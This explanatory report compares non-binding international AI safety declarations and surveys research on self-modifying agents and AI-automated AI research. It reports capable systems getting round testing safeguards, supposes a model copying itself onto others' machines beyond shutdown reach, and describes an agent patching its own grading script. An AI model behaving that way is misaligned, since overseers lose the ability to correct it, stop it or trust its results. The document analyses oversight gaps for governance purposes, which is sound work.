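# Non-binding international principles and self-modifying AI

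## Non-binding AI agreements and what they ask of their signatories

International agreements on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence are mostly declarations, principles and codes of conduct. Governments sign them, and recently AI companies have too, but a signatory that breaks one faces no legal consequence. The main exception is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which is a binding treaty. The best-known non-binding agreements range in date from the 2019 AI Principles of the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich democracies) to a declaration on AI safety that six governments and ten companies signed in Paris on 9 November 2026.

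Each of these texts stays the same until someone negotiates a new one, but the systems it covers keep changing. In the Paris text, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to disclose the capabilities and known risks of their frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time. Suppose that a month later one of those models, working inside the company, writes itself better tools and can now do things it couldn't when the company last described it. The change involves no new agreement or release. Is the old disclosure still good enough? Who would notice that it was out of date, and what would happen if the company didn't update it?

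A self-modifying system is an AI system that changes its own instructions, memory, tools, code or weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model behaves) after its developers have built it. The change can be as small as a note saved for its next session or as large as a round of retraining. In recursive self-improvement, an AI system builds a better AI system, which builds a better one in turn. People may still direct every step, and each gain may be small.

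### Binding and enforced

A treaty is an agreement between states that binds them under international law. A non-binding instrument, or soft law, is an agreed text whose breach has no legal consequence. The parties' intention determines which kind a text is, and they show it mainly through their wording. The British Foreign Office and the US State Department both advise drafters to keep words such as "shall" and "agree" for treaties and to use softer ones in non-binding texts. A treaty normally also has clauses on ratification and on the date it takes effect. The Paris text has no such clauses and no "shall", though it uses "agree" once. Nobody seems to have taken it for a treaty. Global News called it a non-binding communiqué, and Diario Huarpe's *Regulación de la IA* described it as a political declaration without sanctions or compulsory deadlines.

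International law can be binding without being enforced. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by mining Nicaragua's harbours and supporting armed rebels there, and that it owed reparations. The United States vetoed a Security Council resolution that called on it to comply, and it never paid. Because the law was binding, Nicaragua could go to court and win a judgment, but it had no means of collecting. Critics who complain that a declaration on AI "lacks teeth" may therefore want either a legal duty or someone able to penalise violations, and a treaty by default supplies only the legal duty.

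### Obligation, precision and delegation

Sorting texts into law and non-law hides most of what differs between them. Abbott, Keohane, Moravcsik and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, proposed three scales instead:

- *Obligation* is the degree to which a text legally binds its parties. At the bottom is a norm whose authors expressly deny it legal force; at the top is a rule from which no state may exempt itself.
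- *Precision* is how unambiguously the rules define the conduct that they require, authorise or forbid.
- *Delegation* is how much power the parties have given to third parties to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules. Here the scale runs from ordinary diplomacy to an international court.

Legal obligation, precision and delegation can vary independently. A treaty can bind states to something so vague that no one could show a breach, and a voluntary code can specify an exact test and name the laboratory that will run it. All seven of the main non-binding AI texts score zero on legal obligation, but they differ on precision and delegation. The grades are judgements, and a reader could fairly move several of them by a step.

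| Text | Signatories | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles (2019, revised 2024) | OECD members and other states; the US but not China | None in law; a formal recommendation of the OECD's council | Low: ten broad principles | Low: an OECD committee reports on how states apply them |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 states and the EU; both the US and China | None in law; "encourage", "focus on" | Low: an agenda for joint study and policy | None |
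| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct (2023) | The G7 governments issued it for companies to adopt | None in law; voluntary | Low to medium: 11 actions, with a list of risks to test for | Low: the OECD publishes companies' reports on themselves |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments (2024) | 16 companies at launch, including US and Chinese ones | None in law; "commit" | Medium: one deadline, and thresholds that each company sets for itself | None |
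| New Delhi Declaration (2026) | More than 80 states; both the US and China | None in law; voluntary initiatives | Low | None |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (September 2026) | 20 states and the European Commission; neither the US nor China | None in law; "call for", "explore" | Low: mentions thresholds, sets none | None yet; floats a new institution |
| Paris Declaration on AI safety and security (November 2026) | Six states and ten companies; neither the US nor China | None in law; "commit" mixed with "recognize" | Low to medium: some concrete duties, no date or threshold | Almost none: unnamed national authorities and evaluators |

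The OECD Principles consist of five values, such as transparency and accountability, and five recommendations to governments. The 2024 revision added the idea that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that behaves in undesired ways, an early form of the shutdown promise in the Paris text.

All 28 governments at the Bletchley Park summit and the EU signed its declaration, according to Computer Weekly. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they "encourage" those concerned to be open about their plans for measuring and limiting harmful capabilities, and they list "issues of control" among the things to prevent. Their own agenda "will focus on" identifying shared risks and building policies, a commitment so general that it seems hard to break.

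The Hiroshima code dates from the same week. Courthouse News described it as an 11-point voluntary code for AI companies. The G7 governments' list of risks that companies should test for includes models that copy themselves or train other models, which is closer to recursive self-improvement than anything in the other six texts.

The Seoul commitments come closest to setting a rule that a signatory could visibly break. In May 2024, sixteen companies, including Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu, each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. Each company was to state the thresholds at which a model's risk would become intolerable, and promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. But each company sets its own thresholds, and no outsider is responsible for deciding whether a model has crossed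 one.

The New Delhi declaration has the most signatories and about the thinnest text. It deals mainly with access to AI and its benefits, and it cites voluntary initiatives such as a charter for spreading the technology and a shared set of safety tools. The two declarations that both the US and China signed, Bletchley and New Delhi, are among the vaguest of the seven. Seven cases prove little, but we would expect this pattern if each additional signatory can have a clause removed.

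### The Call for Control

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call for Control on 21 September 2026. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives the full text. Its 22 signatures, two of them Finnish, represent 20 states and the European Commission. The signatories include Germany, Spain, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, as the Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

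The agreement makes three calls. It calls for companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. No company signed the agreement, and a test in a company's own protocol is required only by that company's rules unless a government makes it law, which the signatories did not promise to do.

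The next call concerns governments and regional organisations, which should "further develop and coordinate" common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and ensure that countries in all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. These duties fall on the signatories themselves, but a government could claim to have met them by attending a meeting. Last, UN member states should "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold, a stated level of ability meant to trigger a response. This is the most ambitious item in the text, yet states would only have to explore it. The signatories set no date for any of the three calls, put no number on the thresholds and named no existing body to check anything.

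### The Paris Declaration, promise by promise

Seven weeks later President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about fifty leaders, executives and researchers, in person and by video. The resulting declaration is longer and more concrete than the Call, and companies signed it alongside states. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text. The declaration's promises vary considerably in strength, and the quickest way to tell how strong each one is is to look at its verb.

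| Who | Verb | To what | Qualification or checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| All signatories | "are committed to" | A common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks | Builds on existing frameworks |
| All signatories | "agree to" | Publish evaluation findings in a standard format, with a shared public repository | Only "non-sensitive" findings |
| All signatories | "commit to" | Ensure strict compliance with safety standards across the model's lifecycle | Standards that national authorities set or recognise; unnamed third-party evaluators |
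| Developers | "commit to" | Disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks | None |
| Developers | "commit to" | Support evaluation by independent experts | "Where appropriate", in proportion to the risk, consistent with existing practice |
| Developers | "commit to" | Build mechanisms to shut models down, in training and internal use too | Only operations "within their control" |
| Developers | "are committed to working on" | A clear governance structure with independent oversight | Overseer unnamed |
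| Developers | "recognize the importance" | Continuous risk management, real-time monitoring of emergent capabilities, internal adversarial testing | None |
| Developers | "acknowledge" | The risk when someone strips the safeguards from a model | Balanced against the benefits of open-weight models |
| Governments | "commit to" | Offer confidential channels for whistleblowers | Concerns must rest on "reasonable grounds" |
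| Governments | "recognize the need" | Make sure the law settles who is responsible for large-scale damage | None |
| All signatories | "are committed to" | Information sharing, reporting and early warning | None |
| All signatories | "recognize the value" | Agree on classes of incident and share timely news of serious ones | Strengthens existing arrangements |
| All signatories | "recognize the value … of exploring" | Whether a new cooperation mechanism would help | Scope left open |

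No row has a date or a number. The text names only one body, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing institutes. The signatories merely "recognize the role" that it can play in making results comparable, and it has no power to check anyone. The text also does not define a frontier model, so it is unclear whether a company such as Synthesia, known for AI video avatars, has taken on the developers' duties.

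Signatories "commit" to measures they are already taking or can arrange alone, such as disclosure, off-switches and whistleblower channels, but only "recognize" the need for measures that would cost them money or restrict them, such as liability for large-scale damage and the sharing of incident reports. News coverage can easily miss this difference. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reported that policy makers had committed themselves to clarifying responsibility for large-scale harm, but they had only recognized that someone needs to clarify it.

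The promise of "strict compliance" may turn out to be the most demanding in the list, but it is only as strong as the standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised. Where there are no such standards, a developer complies by doing nothing. The text also does not specify which authority is competent for OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft, which are all based in a country that did not sign.

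The Paris Declaration is broader but less precise than the 2024 Seoul commitments. It covers governments, whistleblowers and incident reports, which Seoul did not, but it has no deadline like Seoul's, no thresholds, and no promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, singled out the lack of shared risk limits and reported that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the text lacks teeth. According to ABC Color, the French presidency presented the declaration as the first to gather company commitments behind a coordinated international response to the most advanced models. Companies had already made commitments in Seoul, so the new element is that companies and governments made theirs in the same text.

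### Who signed in Paris

The official lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia) and four civil-society signatories, including Yoshua Bengio's research organisation LawZero. The Dutch government's page adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and leaves out Sakana AI.

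At least Japan's inclusion among the signatories on the Dutch page appears to be a mistake. Its chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said that Tokyo had decided not to sign because no particular approach should be prejudged at this stage, according to elbalad.news' *رئيسة وزراء اليابان تدعو إلى تعاون دولي*. The nine states on the Dutch page also match France plus the eight countries whose leaders attended, according to ABC Color's list, so someone in The Hague most likely copied the attendance list. Stanciuc, writing later the same day, still counted six signatories.

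The wording of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) varies between copies. In the Élysée's copy and the Dutch copy, the signatories see an urgent need for results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management "and verification". The Canadian copy omits "verification". This is probably an accident of drafting, but it shows one practical drawback of informality. The Paris signatories appointed no depositary, which for a treaty is the state or organisation that keeps the authentic text and the list of parties and can answer questions about them.

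Five of the six states had already signed the Call for Control, so France, the host, was the only new government. The companies are the main addition, though the missing signatories matter as much. Stanciuc reported that the US did not sign, although its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, and that China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Neither government's list includes xAI or any Chinese developer. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* questioned how effective the commitments could be without the two countries that lead the field. The text remains open to new signatories.

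China's absence does not obviously reflect disagreement with the substance of the Call for Control. Courthouse News reported that at Bletchley in 2023, China's vice minister of technology, Wu Zhaohui, said that AI should always remain under human control and that people should be able to review, monitor and trace it. This is close to the Call's central sentence. Japan refused to sign even though the text has no legal force, presumably because it expected signing to have some drawback, if only less freedom to argue for a different approach later.

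### Autonomy, shutdown and internal use

The Call for Control opens by reporting that capable systems had already got round testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and broken into real systems. From this its signatories conclude that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". The text does not make any particular person responsible for maintaining that control, and it does not address autonomy as such or shutting a system down. It calls for "pre-deployment" testing, but a model that a company uses only internally, to write code or to help train the next model, may never undergo this testing. Such use is called internal deployment, and it is probably where AI systems will do most of their work on building other AI systems.

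The Paris text covers more of what happens inside a company. Its common evaluation framework is to focus particularly on misuse and on risks from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control", where misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Signatories also see value in reporting certain events to each other, including serious "AI control incidents". The shutdown promise expressly covers training and internal use. This is the most useful clause in either text for a self-modifying system, because an off-switch works the same way on every version of the model, while a published list of capabilities describes only the version tested.

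The clause has two gaps. First, developers promised to have the mechanism but did not say when they would use it. Diario Huarpe pointed out that no international authority has the power to order a halt, and that the text leaves open how anyone would stop a system spread over many servers. Second, the words "within their control" exclude copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded, which is reasonable because no developer can recall them. But the words would also exclude a copy that a model had placed on someone else's machines, when people would most want a way to shut it down.

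Neither text mentions self-improvement, self-modification or the automation of AI research. The Paris text names only one way of altering a model, "abliteration", in which people edit the weights of an open model so that it stops refusing harmful requests. Several phrases are close to the subject: evaluation methods should "keep pace" with capabilities, safety standards apply "across the model lifecycle", and developers recognise the importance of watching for emergent capabilities in real time. A lawyer could argue that a lifecycle includes every version a model makes of itself, or that recursive self-improvement is the clearest example of growing autonomy. Both readings are sensible, but a company could defend a narrower one just as well, and the signatories gave nobody the authority to decide between them.

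### The case for texts of this kind

Defenders of non-binding agreements argue first that they can be made quickly. Wyckoff (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, argued that networked, distributed governance is the only form of international cooperation that can respond to the pace of AI development, and that it should be widened rather than consolidated. Events in autumn 2026 offer some support for the argument about speed. The Paris meeting took place seven weeks after the Call for Control, and no parliament had to ratify anything. But only the agreement to act came quickly. The common framework, the repository and the incident classes do not exist yet, and because they have no deadlines, nobody can tell whether they are late.

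The argument about who can join seems stronger. Companies cannot be parties to a treaty between states, so a treaty on frontier models would bind a developer only after a state had passed a law to implement it. A developer can sign a declaration directly. This matters for shutdown, because the company that runs the servers is the one that can shut a model down, and its promise is worth more than a government's promise to look into the matter. The weakness is that companies are also free to stay out. Google and Meta signed at Seoul but did not join at Paris, and nothing in either text could have required them to.

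Critics reply that the method has already failed. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the University of Ottawa's Centre for Law, Technology and Society, told Global News that he objected to nothing in the Paris statement, but that without regulators to follow it up "it will never work". Matthias Spielkamp of the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch had objected to the Call for Control on different grounds, as cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reported. He said a worldwide agreement takes years to negotiate, while the EU and the US government could already enforce existing European legislation and laws against hacking, with prison terms for executives or fines in the billions. His objection applies to a treaty at least as much as to a declaration. Relying on existing laws would also leave a gap, because they stop at the borders of the governments that made them.

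The remaining defence of soft law is that it can serve as a draft for hard law. The EU's AI Act is good evidence of this, since it took its definition of an AI system largely from the OECD's. The Paris text could work in a similar way because its signatories promised to meet standards that national authorities "recognized" as well as those the authorities had established. An authority could recognise a technical standard, revise it as models change, and expect the signing companies to follow it. This would add precision and a little delegation without reopening the declaration, provided that some authority does it.

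Nuclear safety shows both the limits and the value of non-binding agreements. In 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency issued voluntary guidelines on when a state should tell its neighbours about a release of radioactive material. When the reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government kept quiet until monitors in Sweden detected the fallout. Five months later states adopted a binding convention on early notification, partly because negotiators could work quickly from the existing guidelines.

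## How AI systems change themselves and build their successors

An AI agent consists mainly of a model, stored as a very large file of weights, and an ordinary program called a scaffold or harness. The scaffold sends the model instructions, runs the commands the model writes, controls when the agent tries again or stops, and provides tools and files for keeping notes. An agent can rewrite its notes, tools, scaffold or weights. It can also do research that helps a company build a successor model. These changes differ greatly in cost and in how much of them an outsider can see.

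| What changes | What goes in | What happens | What comes out | Who usually approves | Trace for an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, memory and tools | A task and feedback on earlier attempts | The model writes a note, a new instruction or a small program for later use | The same model and scaffold with different files | Nobody, case by case | None, unless the operator shares its logs |
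| The scaffold | The agent's own code and test results | An agent edits the code and a benchmark scores the new version | A new agent around the same model | An automatic test that people designed | A history of code changes, which the developer holds |
| The weights | New text or tasks | The model writes training material and a training procedure adjusts the weights | An altered model | An automatic test | A new weights file, which the developer holds |
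| The next model | Research goals, data and a lot of computing power | AI systems write code, run experiments and analyse results | A different model | Researchers and managers | Little until the company releases the model or describes it |

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) sorts self-modification in nearly the same way, but it separates instructions from memory and has no category for building a successor.

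### Notes, instructions and tools

The smallest changes leave the model and the scaffold's main code as they are. In a method called Self-Refine, a model answers a question, criticises its answer, then uses the criticism to answer again. Other agents save a reflection on a failed attempt, or code that worked, and load it the next time. Live-SWE-Agent, a programming agent from 2025, builds itself new tools while working on a task. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes it as the first software agent able to evolve continuously while it runs.

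Improvement of this kind tends to stall when the model judges its own work. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang report that gains from Self-Refine level off after a few rounds, and that models without outside feedback often fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse. Tools are easier to judge than arguments, because the agent can run a tool and see whether it works.

None of this involves a training run or a release. Two customers who start with identical agents may have noticeably different ones a month later, and if the notes stay on the customers' machines, the developer may not know that the agents differ.

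### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber once proposed a "Gödel machine", a program that may rewrite any part of itself as soon as it has proved that the rewrite will help. For anything like a modern AI agent, such proofs are out of reach in practice. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts from one simple programming agent with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The model inside it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment, stays frozen throughout. Only the code around it changes, in a loop:

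1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. A high score raises an agent's chances and a large number of working offspring lowers them, but no agent's chance ever falls to zero.
2. The parent reads the records of its own performance on test tasks and proposes a feature to add.
3. The parent writes that feature into its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest candidates go on to a set of 200.
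5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

A child can join the archive with a worse score than its parent. The best agent's lineage includes two such drops, at iterations 4 and 56. When the researchers removed the archive and always built on the latest version, one bad edit made later progress harder. When they kept the archive but had the original agent write all the edits, the gains tapered off early.

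After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50% of its tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000. The edits were mundane. For instance, the agent gave itself a way to view a file by line numbers instead of all at once, and it began making several attempts at a problem and having another model choose the best.

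The most important result for disclosure came from a transfer test, in which the researchers put a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into the evolved scaffold. That model solved 19.0% of the tasks in the starting scaffold and 59.5% in the evolved one, with the same weights. The starting scaffold was deliberately bare, so a company's own product would have started from a higher score and probably gained less. Even so, a statement about what a model can do is incomplete unless it specifies the scaffold.

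The system accepted individual edits based on benchmark results, without human approval. The researchers confined the agents to isolated environments, limited their running time and monitored the changes. They reported no harmful behaviour. The archive recorded every agent's full ancestry, and the researchers promised to publish it, which would give outsiders about as good a record as they could ask for. But publication was the researchers' choice, and a company running the same loop could keep its archive private.

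Work in 2026 has focused on the parts of the loop that the original left fixed. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents by how well their descendants perform. Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, try to predict whether an edit will help before testing it. With GPT-4o, their method raised the average score on a set of unseen Python problems from 81.2% to 87.0% over twelve runs. The Huxley method reached 85.1% on the same testing budget, and the difference could be due to chance. Darzi and colleagues also cite a score of 93.3% on Polyglot for a third system, the Mendel Gödel machine. It used a much newer model than the 2025 experiments did, so comparing the two scores does not show how much the loop itself has improved.

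In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that tells an agent what to improve, and agents could not change it. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure part of the code that agents can edit. This made little difference on programming tasks, but it let the system work on other kinds of tasks without people having to redesign the procedure. Accuracy at predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper rose from zero to 71%, though the zero is misleading because the first agent gave its answers in the wrong format.

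They then tested whether the system had become better at improving. They took improvers that had evolved on paper review and robotics and had them produce agents for a new task, grading mathematical proofs. The original improver had achieved a median gain of zero in 50 iterations. The evolved ones produced substantial gains, nearly all of which came from the improver rather than the accompanying task-solving code. This is evidence of a general skill at improving agents, although Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say it does not establish self-accelerating improvement. The underlying models stayed frozen in these experiments too.

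### SEAL

Changing a model's weights requires training, and the usual obstacle is finding good material to train on. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own training material. Their system, SEAL, has two nested loops.

In the inner loop, the model reads a short passage and writes a list of its implications, called a self-edit. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is ordinary training on example text, then adjusts the model's weights using the passage and the self-edit. In symbols, θ′ = SFT(θ, SE), where θ is the old weights, SE is the self-edit and θ′ is the new weights. The updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it.

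The outer loop teaches the model to write better self-edits. The model writes five self-edits for each of 50 passages, and the system tests each one separately. For each passage, the self-edit whose θ′ gives the best answers receives a reward of 1, and the other four receive 0. The model then trains on the self-edits that received a 1, so that its next ones resemble them, and the process repeats.

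The researchers ran two rounds of this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and compared it with other sources of training material:

| What the model trained on | Correct answers after learning one passage | After learning 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passages alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passages plus the model's own notes, without the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
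| Passages plus notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passages plus SEAL's notes | 47.0% | 43.8% |

About half of the gain on single passages came from writing notes at all, and the other half from learning to write better ones. The small model was a slightly better source of its own training material than GPT-4.1, a far larger model. In a second experiment, an even smaller model chose its training settings for visual puzzles, and 72.5% of its self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 20% without the outer loop. But the researchers used only eight test puzzles, selected because the model could solve them with the right settings, and settings chosen by people reached 100%.

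SEAL has clear limits. As the model absorbed one passage after another, its performance on earlier ones gradually declined, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Gains also shrank after the second round, and the reward depends on someone supplying questions with known answers. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any code that changes the system, but SEAL and this follow-up both restrict self-edits to training data and a few settings, leaving people to determine the rest of the training process.

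Each trial update took 30 to 45 seconds. Two rounds of 50 passages, with five self-edits per passage, make 500 trials, which would take roughly four to six hours if run one after another. Someone using the model over the internet would see only that some answers had changed.

### AI research on the next model

A system can also work on a separate model that will replace it. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes trying the simplest version of this as an ordinary user. He asked an AI system to train as large a language model from scratch as it could in its current environment, without telling it how, and it did the whole job. When he asked for improvements, it tried and evaluated several, apparently with some success. The resulting model was far weaker than the system that built it, mainly because an ordinary user gets so little computing power. The experiment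 shows that AI can carry out many of the steps unaided, but leaves open whether it can find the new ideas needed to make a successor better than itself.

The systems inside the companies are stronger and have more hardware. The simplest measure of their contribution is the share of code that AI writes. The Next Web's headline was *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, while The Decoder's headline about the same announcement put the share at over 90%. This share is a poor measure of research, because code is only one ingredient and AI makes it easy to produce more code than anyone needs.

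Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings, so Claude helps determine its own score, and a new version of the rater could change the figure even if Claude's role stayed the same. A rise this large in six months is hard to attribute to the raters alone, but the exact figure deserves little weight until someone outside the company has repeated the exercise.

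In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the milestone of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the agent tasks counted as successful in the four-to-eight-hour range had still needed a person to intervene.

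Public tests show a similar trend. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems managed this about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. But reproducing a paper is a much narrower task than deciding what to investigate. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all of the engineering in two case studies, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are very few, though a run with an OpenAI model on one of them had a similar outcome.

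### Evidence for a self-sustaining loop

People mean different things by recursive self-improvement, and some disagreements about whether it has begun are only about the definition. Conitzer describes how this came up almost immediately in a working group at an AI safety event in October 2026. He thinks recursive self-improvement is already happening if the term covers any process in which AI speeds up the creation of the next AI while people do the remaining steps. A self-sustaining loop is a stronger claim, because each generation must be enough better than the last at improving AI that progress continues or accelerates without a matching increase in human effort.

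The most direct test so far comes from Weco AI, a company that makes AI research agents. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system in which one agent rewrites the scaffold of another that does AI research tasks, such as training a model to a target score. The system grades each rewrite on data that the agent being revised never sees, and keeps it only if it beats the best grade so far. In eight days the first agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system kept seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own production agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. The final agent also matched or beat the production agent on four outside benchmarks.

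This is a real achievement for an unattended program, though Weco supplied both systems being compared. But Weco's human-built agent did the improving throughout the run. The agent it was improving never took over that job, so the loop was not fully closed and the run could not have shown acceleration.

In a separate experiment, which they call the ignition test, Srikanth and colleagues took an agent from the middle of the eight-day run and made it the improver. They compared it with the human-built improver over three runs of 50 steps each. The average final grades were 0.780 for the evolved improver and 0.782 for the human-built one. The evolved one may have been faster, getting near its final level in about 20 steps instead of 40, but the runs varied too much to tell. The researchers call the result inconclusive and say a decisive version would be prohibitively expensive.

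*Hyperagents* and the control experiments on the Darwin Gödel Machine provide decent evidence that agents can become better at improving agents, but there is no good evidence yet that this compounds. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang similarly conclude from the wider literature that current self-improvement loops level off, and that no deployed system has convincingly improved its underlying capacity to improve. They also point out that the loops depend on benchmarks built by people. Once an agent has learned all it can from one benchmark, it needs a harder one, and people still write most of them.

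The companies' own experience is consistent with this. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace, despite the rise in its automation index. Amdahl's law explains part of the gap. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). If Claude finished its 26% instantly and had no effect on the rest, the whole process would run only about 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the pace would require AI to take over at least half of the work. The calculation is crude, since a share of the work is not the same as a share of the time and Claude also assists with tasks that it doesn't lead. But it shows why automating a large share of the work can speed up the whole only modestly, and why the effect could grow quickly once the share passes half.

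The Decoder reported that Anthropic sees itself in a scenario where efficiency keeps rising and people keep control of the direction. The company considers a stall unlikely because the trends have not flattened so far, and it treats a fully recursive process as a separate scenario. The evidence is consistent with Anthropic's description, but much of it comes from Anthropic, and outsiders cannot check whether the company has moved into the fully recursive scenario.

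### Frequency, cost and human approval

A rule calling for a review after every change would lead to many reviews. In just one experiment by a small company, AIDE² produced about twelve proposals a day and accepted nearly one a day. Notes and tools can change within a single task. Most of these changes are trivial, but some are not, such as the scaffold that tripled Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score, and testing is needed to tell them apart.

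Many of the changes also need little computing power. Training a new frontier model takes a data centre, which is hard to hide, but the Darwin Gödel Machine's run cost about as much as a used car, and SEAL's trial updates could finish overnight. Someone who watches only for large training runs would miss both. When the changes happen during internal deployment, the public may see only the last of many versions.

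Requiring a person to approve each significant change would noticeably slow development at companies under pressure to keep up with competitors. Human review of code has already become the bottleneck inside Anthropic, according to The Next Web. Conitzer worries about the quality of the approval. He compares the situation to that of a judge deciding on bail who sees that an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple program on a familiar question, engineers seem unlikely to overrule a much more capable system on a question they only partly understand.

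AIDE² is a small example of what such a reviewer would face. Srikanth and colleagues found the evolved agents hard to interpret and couldn't tell which components were responsible for their performance. One added rule was meant to stop the agent from choosing a solution that had scored well by luck, but it never changed a choice in the runs they replayed. In another edit, the agent changed how its own work was scored by patching a grading script that failed every test case whenever one of them failed. The patch fixed a real bug, but a reviewer who approved it because the agent described it as "a narrow, low-risk intervention" would also have approved a harmful patch with the same description.

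## How fast international texts change compared with AI

Legislators and diplomats revise rules in steps, often years apart, while the technology those rules cover keeps changing. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, and his co-editors on a 2011 book about the subject called this the pacing problem. A rule can fall behind because nobody revises it, or because the revision takes so long that it fits an earlier version of the technology.

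Policymakers need evidence to act on AI, but by the time it is clear it may be too late, a UN scientific panel warned in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Governments that act earlier to prevent serious harm may misjudge the danger, and the longer a revision takes, the longer the mistake stays in place.

### From first proposal to effect

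| Text | Starting point | Later steps | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles (non-binding) | Adoption, May 2019 | Revision, May 2024 | 5 years between versions |
| Council of Europe convention on AI (treaty) | Work on feasibility, 2019 | Adoption, May 2024; first signatures, September 2024; one ratification by October 2026 | About 7 years, and not in force |
| EU AI Act (binding EU law) | Proposal, April 2021 | Powers over general-purpose models, August 2026; high-risk duties, December 2027 and August 2028 | 5 years 3 months to the powers; 6 years 7 months and 7 years 3 months to the duties |
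| UN talks on autonomous weapons | First expert meeting, May 2014 | Guiding principles, 2019; mandate to draft an instrument, November 2026; target date, 2028 | 12½ years to the mandate; about 14 to the target |
| Bletchley and Paris declarations (non-binding) | Bletchley, November 2023 | Paris, November 2026 | 3 years between texts |

The OECD made one smaller change in between, a new definition of an AI system in November 2023.

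The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, drew up the first binding treaty on AI. According to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*, the 46 members, the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, worked on it for two years. The treaty takes effect three to four months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU, which is not a Council member. Four more signatories, including at least three member states, must therefore ratify the treaty before it binds anyone in full.

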